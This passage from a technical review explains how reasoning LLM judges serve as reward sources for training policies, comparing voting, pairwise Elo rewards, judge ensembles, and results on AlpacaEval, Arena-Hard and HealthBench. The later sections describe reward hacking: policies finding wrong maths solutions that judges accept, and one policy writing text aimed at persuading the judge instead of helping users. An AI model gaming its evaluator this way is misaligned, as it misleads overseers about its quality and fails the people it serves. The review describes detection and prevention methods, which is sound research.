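Contradictory verdicts partly cancel. If answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1 by the same margin, those three verdicts add nothing to any row. Position bias doesn't cancel this way, because the judge sees each pair in only one order.

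A binary verdict doesn't show how much better one response is than the other, so Hong and colleagues divide each verdict by the length of the judge's reasoning. They argue that long reasoning often indicates that the responses are close in quality. A verdict reached after 500 tokens counts four times as much as one reached after 2,000.

They trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older set of conversations. The judges that write short explanations took four votes on each comparison, while Think-RM gave one long judgment. A policy trained on scores from a Bradley-Terry model served as a baseline. The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate estimates the result if the answers were equally long:

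| Source of the reward | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.5% | 31.1% | 2,296 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 27.5% | 33.1% | 2,300 |
| Human-style judge, 4 votes | 31.9% | 40.3% | 2,430 |
| QwQ-style judge, 4 votes | 31.7% | 41.1% | 2,408 |
| Think-RM, binary | 31.6% | 47.2% | 2,838 |
| Think-RM, graded | 31.9% | 42.7% | 2,574 |

Long reasoning and voting did equally well on the length-controlled rate. Binary Think-RM led by six to seven points on the raw rate, but its policy also wrote answers about 17% longer than those of the policies trained with votes. The extra text may have made the answers more complete, or it may only have made GPT-4 more likely to choose them. Length control can't distinguish the two, because it removes the benefit of length in both cases.

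Other experiments give some reason for suspicion. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a penalty for length cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. Answers didn't need the extra length to score well, though the limit may have hurt the longer ones by cutting them off.

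Hong and colleagues attribute the tie in length-controlled rates to the training prompts, which they consider easy. The two kinds of judge agreed with HH-RLHF's labels about equally often, 64.4% for the short judge and 65.0% for Think-RM. Such low accuracy could equally reflect noisy labels. Either way, Think-RM's large lead on RM-Bench maths was unlikely to make much difference in this training. Hong and colleagues also capped Think-RM's judgments at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some short.

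### Training without known answers

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports a harder use of long judgments, training a policy on questions for which the judge had no reference answers. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, wrote eight answers to each question. RRM-32B compared each answer with four others chosen at random, for 32 comparisons per question. The Elo ratings from these comparisons served as rewards for GRPO. Accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro rose steadily during training.

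Comparing every pair of answers once would take only 28 judgments, fewer than the 32 random matches. If each answer draws its opponents independently, those 32 matches cover about 23 of the 28 pairs on average and repeat some of them.

The study also used the judges to label 80,000 pairs of responses for training a policy with DPO. It then tested the resulting versions of Qwen2.5-7B on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests:

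| Labels from | Arena-Hard score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.3 | 16.7 to 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 48.9 to 54.8 |
| RRM-7B | 53.8 | 52.1 to 55.7 |
| RRM-32B | 55.4 | 52.8 to 58.1 |

Preference training produced most of the improvement, whichever labeller was used. RRM-32B's lead of 3.5 points over GPT-4o is promising, but the intervals overlap. The study didn't use DirectJudge as a labeller, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from reasoning.

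### Do more votes make a better reward?

Random and systematic errors affect training differently. Suppose a judge gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but flips the reward at random 8% of the time. A correct answer then earns 0.92 on average and a wrong one 0.08, so training still favors correct answers, with some noise. More votes or more training examples reduce the noise. If the judge instead always accepts one kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, however many votes each answer gets.

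In *HybridResearcher*, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested voted rewards by using reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions that require both a database and a web search. A judge decided whether each final answer was right, by a single verdict in one run and by a majority of five in the other. The agent's average success rate over eight attempts rose from 23.8% before training to 25.2% with one verdict and 27.2% with five, so voting more than doubled the gain.

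The difference amounts to about 19 of 960 attempts, so it needs replication. A single verdict differed from the majority in 8.2% of cases overall. The rate was 12.2% when the agent had to search before querying the database, and 1.2% when the order was reversed. Voting should therefore matter far more for questions that require searching first. Hong and colleagues' short judges also used votes in training, but without a one-vote control.

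Mixing different judges has given less consistent results. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a policy on the average of two judges' scores and got 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when they ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. They did this by setting the reward of each such answer to the group's average, which gives it an advantage of zero, so it doesn't affect training.

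The best version also gave more weight to the more confident judge and reached 0.364. However, one of its two judges was GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the test.

In *EvoLM* (2026), combining five judges with 1 to 4 billion parameters lowered the policy's score. The policy trained with a single judge scored 69.3%, while those trained with five ways of combining the judges scored 66.2% to 67.7%. The small model used as the training judge also evaluated the policies, which may have favoured the single-judge policy.

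### When a policy exploits the judge's errors

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits its judge, earning higher rewards without giving better answers. A judge's error can lead to this even if it is too rare to affect a benchmark. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a feature that the judge wrongly rewards, and training doubles the odds of such an answer every 100 steps. The feature appears in about 11% of answers after 700 steps and about half after 1,000.

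In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy on school maths problems, with a reward based on the probability that an evaluating model gave to the answer being correct. The policy's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Averaging the rewards of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the models accepted.

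Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether judges that reason are harder to exploit on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. They treated a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale of 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others first learned to copy the gold standard's reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, with a reward for scoring close to it.

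Each judge then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold standard scored the policies on new requests. Agreement in the table is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls in the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls in the end |
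| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Falls in the end |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed responses did not predict whether policies trained with that judge would exploit it. The 14-billion-parameter judge, using rubrics that the gold standard wrote for each request, had the highest agreement, but its policies still exploited it. The 4-billion-parameter judge with copied reasoning had the lowest agreement, yet its policies kept improving by the gold standard's measure.

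More reasoning also helped by that measure. Judges with 8 billion parameters that used about 40, 200 and 980 tokens per judgment had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Exploitation was worst in the policies trained with the shortest judgments, and the policies trained with the longest judgments performed best on average.

But the rising scores did not mean better answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from one of the successful policies and found that it consistently wrote text to persuade the judge instead of helping the user. The gold standard still accepted this text after they changed its instructions to warn against it. The policy also won about 90% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

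Policies could therefore exploit all the judges. The curves probably differ because a judge trained on the gold standard's reasoning makes many of the same errors. A policy that exploits those errors gets high scores from both the judge and the gold standard, whereas a policy trained with a non-reasoning judge exploits errors that the gold standard can detect. Long reasoning removed some of the smaller judges' errors, but not the ones they shared with the gold standard.

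Pairwise judges showed the same pattern. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long as it did with scores, and the policy again learned to exploit the judge.

Checking judgments against known answers is one way to detect a policy that is learning to exploit its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and tracks how well it separates right from wrong answers as the policy changes. If the judge gets worse at this during training, the policy is learning to exploit it. The paper uses the known answers only for this check, not for the reward.

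Known answers can also help prevent exploitation. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluating model the correct answer on 10% of the training problems, the policy's accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.
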